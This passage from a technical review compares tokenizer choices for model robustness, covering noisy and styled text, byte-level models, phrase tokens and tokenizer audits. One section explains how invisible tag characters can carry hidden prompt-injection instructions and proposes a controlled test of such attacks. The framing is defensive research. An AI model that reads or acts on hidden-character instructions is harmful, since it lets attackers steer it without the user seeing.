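Models trained with Llama 3.2's tokenizer had an average drop of 0.26 with 300 million parameters, 0.26 with one billion and 0.22 with seven billion. The difference between the two larger models is almost as large as the range across the thirteen tokenizers other than TokenMonster, which runs from 0.22 to 0.27. Results also varied by chance. Three one-billion-parameter models with the same tokenizer but different random starting values had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. TokenMonster's lead is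 larger than this variation, but most of the other tokenizers' averages are too close together to rank.

Larger models handled typos, scanning errors and similar noise in English better, with the drop falling from 0.20 in the smallest model to 0.09 in the largest. For styled Unicode, the drop stayed between 0.57 and 0.60 across model sizes.

Training on far more text may help even with styled Unicode. The released Qwen3-8B dropped by 0.30 there, compared with 0.57 for the small model with the same tokenizer. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but a tokenizer's result in a small experiment clearly doesn't predict its result in a large commercial model.

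Developers can also train for robustness directly. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing a given share of characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as removing the same share of words. A changed character can break up a familiar token, much as an inserted invisible character does, while a missing word leaves the tokens around it intact.

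How much a word breaks up depends on the tokenizer, so models differed more in their response to character changes than to missing words. Across 18 language models, the spread was 4.8% of the mean for character changes and 2.0% for missing words. Tao and colleagues found that training on noisy text improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% without harming performance on clean text. But they studied random errors, so the result may not hold for changes an attacker chooses.

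### Better reading can open a hidden channel

These robustness scores don't measure resistance to prompt injection. TokSuite contains no injection test, and its models have no instruction tuning, so they only choose between given answers. Its invisible characters are zero-width, and it reports no results for tag characters or variation selectors, although tag characters carried the hidden instructions in most of the attacks described earlier.

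A tokenizer that fixes a blind spot can also create a hidden channel, making a robust model easier to attack. Two models can get the same score on text with stray zero-width characters for different reasons. One has learned to ignore the characters, which is harmless. The other has learned to represent unusual characters accurately, which a model needs to do to read a hidden message.

The TokSuite models would suit the controlled test of hidden instructions proposed earlier, because they are public and share an architecture and sources of training text. A researcher would only have to give all fourteen the same instruction tuning, with some text in tag characters. But models with a billion parameters may be too weak to follow even visible instructions reliably, and the test would then need larger versions.

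### Byte-level models and learned segmentation

A pure byte model has a very small vocabulary, so few of its tokens can be under-trained. A typo changes only a few bytes instead of breaking up a familiar token. In TokSuite, English spelling errors caused a drop of 0.06 with ByT5's tokenizer, compared with a mean of 0.14.

Using bytes as tokens makes the input longer. ByT5's tokenizer uses an average of 4.40 tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word, while Llama 3.2's uses 1.26 and 1.94. Alqahtani and colleagues argue that bytes move the problem of tokenizer design into the model, which then has to learn to identify words and their parts.

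Newer designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes into larger units inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, and H-Net learns where to divide the text during training. BLT performed comparably to Llama 3 while using half the computation to generate text, according to a figure cited in *Beyond Perplexity* (2026).

Such figures depend on how researchers count computation. *Bolmo* (2025) points out that one published comparison overstated the computation needed by its subword model, which uses an ordinary tokenizer, by up to about 25%. The comparison counted 0.42 billion operations per byte for that model, including 0.085 billion for its input vectors, while byte models need almost none for theirs.

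Several groups have tested these designs on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. They altered the text by adding extra spacing, removing characters, repeating characters, capitalizing random letters, or capitalizing everything.

- *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), which introduced H-Net, matched the models in data and computation and trained them only on clean text. Every byte-level model was more robust than the one with a tokenizer. A simple version of H-Net still scored only 30.9% on text with extra spacing, where guessing gives 25%.
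- *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also found that two byte-level models clearly outperformed a Llama 3.2 model with a tokenizer. The one that adapted its rule for dividing text did best on nearly every type of noise.
- *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports a much smaller gain. Its model averaged 29.00% over clean and altered text, compared with 27.73% for a standard Transformer. Both scores are so close to guessing that they say little about useful robustness.

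Altıntaş and colleagues found no such advantage in their own test of released models. BLT-1B dropped by an average of 0.21, the same as the released Llama-3.2-1B. Bolmo-1B lost 0.23 on noisy English, more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models. The researchers suggest that learned segmentation is still a form of tokenization and can fail on text unlike the training data.

The HellaSwag results from the H-Net experiment are better evidence about tokenizer design than the other test, because the compared models were trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. The released models in the other test differed in training, so their weak results could have other causes. But the HellaSwag results cover only five simple changes to English text, and neither test included tag characters or variation selectors.

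Researchers also disagree about how much general ability models lose by using bytes. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte-level models as consistently behind subword models in training efficiency and performance. But *Bolmo* reports byte-level models with one and seven billion parameters that match or beat leading subword models of the same size and come close to them in speed. These findings can both be true, because Bolmo's developers converted trained subword models, and the new models inherited much of what the old ones had learned. Their success shows that conversion works, but training on bytes from the start may still be less efficient.

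Like other models with byte tokens, byte-level models can produce invalid text. *Beyond Perplexity* tracks when models learn to avoid this during training. Software can block invalid sequences, but it cannot stop a model from writing a valid but wrong character.

### Phrases in the vocabulary

A different change to the vocabulary may leave fewer tokens under-trained. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes et al., 2025) presents a tokenizer for English and 22 Indian languages that learns its vocabulary in two stages. It first builds 180,000 entries from words and parts of words, as ordinary BPE does. For the last 20,000 entries, it also merges across spaces, so a common phrase such as "in the morning" can become a single token.

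They compared it with a tokenizer that continued ordinary BPE for the last 20,000 entries, using the same text and a vocabulary of similar size. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with each and, as Land and Bartolo had done, looked for tokens whose vectors resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. The tokenizer with phrases had far fewer such tokens among its last 20,000 entries.

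This fits how BPE works. Its last merges produce the rarest word fragments in the vocabulary, which, unlike common phrases, may hardly occur in training. But Rana and colleagues only ranked the tokens by their vectors and did not check whether the models failed on them. The result is promising, but it rests on suspected tokens in one pair of small models.

A separate comparison with Llama 4's tokenizer measured general ability. Two models trained with equal computation both averaged 27.9% on English benchmarks, and the model whose tokenizer includes phrases scored slightly higher on Indian ones, 39.4% to 38.8%. It also generated 169 tokens per second, compared with 118 for the other model. The tokenizer alone can't easily explain that speedup, because two models of the same size should take about the same time per token. The more dependable saving is that the new tokenizer needs fewer tokens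 for the same text.

Phrase tokens could make a model less consistent, since a word may be its own token or part of a longer one. TokenMonster's design avoids this variation. Rana and colleagues also found that unrestricted merging created tokens that crossed sentence boundaries and could destabilize the model's output, so they prohibited such merges. They did not test how typos or invisible characters affect the phrase tokens.

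Their work also offers a way to change the tokenizer of an existing model. Tokens that both vocabularies contain keep their old vectors. A new token t, which the old tokenizer splits into pieces t₁ to tₖ, starts with the average of their vectors:

e(t) = (1/k) · Σ e(tᵢ)

The researchers replaced the tokenizer of Llama-3.2-1B in this way, then trained only the input and output vectors on 40 billion tokens. The model's average score stayed at 34% on English benchmarks and fell from 58% to 57% on Indian ones, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 32% to 29%. A developer who replaces a chat model's tokenizer this way should repeat all safety tests, because the model's safety training used the old tokens.

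### Testing a tokenizer before training

TokSuite compares complete tokenizers, which differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, normalization and training text all at once, so it can show that one tokenizer did better than another but rarely why. XGLM's result on styled text is an exception, because the effect of its NFKC normalization is easy to trace.

Other projects vary fewer things at a time. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenizers that differ in a single setting. Its models also received the same number of tokens, so the amount of text still varied. The paper warns that the software it used to train Unigram tokenizers performs worse than the original implementation. A poor result for Unigram may therefore reflect the software rather than the algorithm.

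Measuring a tokenizer on a sample of text often takes seconds, while training a model to test it can take weeks. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) examines how much a developer can learn from the quick measurements alone. Meister trained models whose tokenizers differed only in training text, splitting rules and algorithm, then compared the models' results with the tokenizer measurements. Measures of how evenly and predictably a tokenizer uses its vocabulary correlated with how well the model predicted text (a rank correlation of up to 0.80), and measures of how the tokenizer handles digits and line breaks correlated with accuracy on tasks.

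The software also runs sixteen automatic checks and rates each tokenizer as pass, warn or fail. Among other things, the checks test whether the tokenizer can encode every byte, whether decoding restores the original text, and whether ordinary text can produce every vocabulary entry. The checks cover part of the audit described earlier, so developers can rule out faulty tokenizers before spending anything on training. They do not predict how a finished model will respond to hidden instructions.

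### Options compared

None of these choices has been shown to lower the rate of successful injections. The evidence in the last column concerns only the gain stated for each choice.

| Choice | Gain | Cost | Evidence for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC inside the tokenizer | Drop on styled letters of 0.11, compared with a mean of 0.56 for the others | Permanent loss of exponents and letter styles, and the filter must normalize too | Strong for styles that NFKC can undo |
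| Few variants of each word (TokenMonster) | Lowest average drop, 0.17 | Lowest accuracy on ordinary text, many tokens outside English | Moderate: matched models, but an untested explanation |
| Pure bytes | Smaller losses from spelling errors | About four times as many tokens as Llama 3.2's tokenizer | Moderate for spelling, mixed for invisible characters |
| Learned segmentation of bytes | Better results on noisy English, with shorter sequences inside the model | A more complex model, possible invalid output | Mixed: good in matched tests, weak in released models |
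| Phrases in the vocabulary | Fewer suspected under-trained tokens | More variants of the same word | Limited: one pair of small models, no test of behaviour |
| Unigram instead of BPE | Possibly more resistance to small spelling changes | Unclear | Weak: confounded by model family |
| Same tokenizer, training on noisy text | Up to 19% better accuracy under noise | Extra training | Moderate, for random errors only |
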